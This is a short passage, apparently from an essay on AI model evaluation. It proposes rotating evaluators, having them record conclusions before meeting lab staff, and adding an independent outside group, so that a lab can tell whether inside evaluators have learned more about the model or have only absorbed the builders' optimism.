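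Labs could guard against this by replacing evaluators every few months and having new ones write down their conclusions before they meet the staff. They could also give the model to a second group that has no contact with anyone who built it. That group would miss things that only the staff can explain, as Hagner warned in OPERA's case. But if its forecasts stayed well below those of the inside evaluators, the lab would have reason to ask whether those evaluators had learned more about the model or had only spent more time with people who believed in it.
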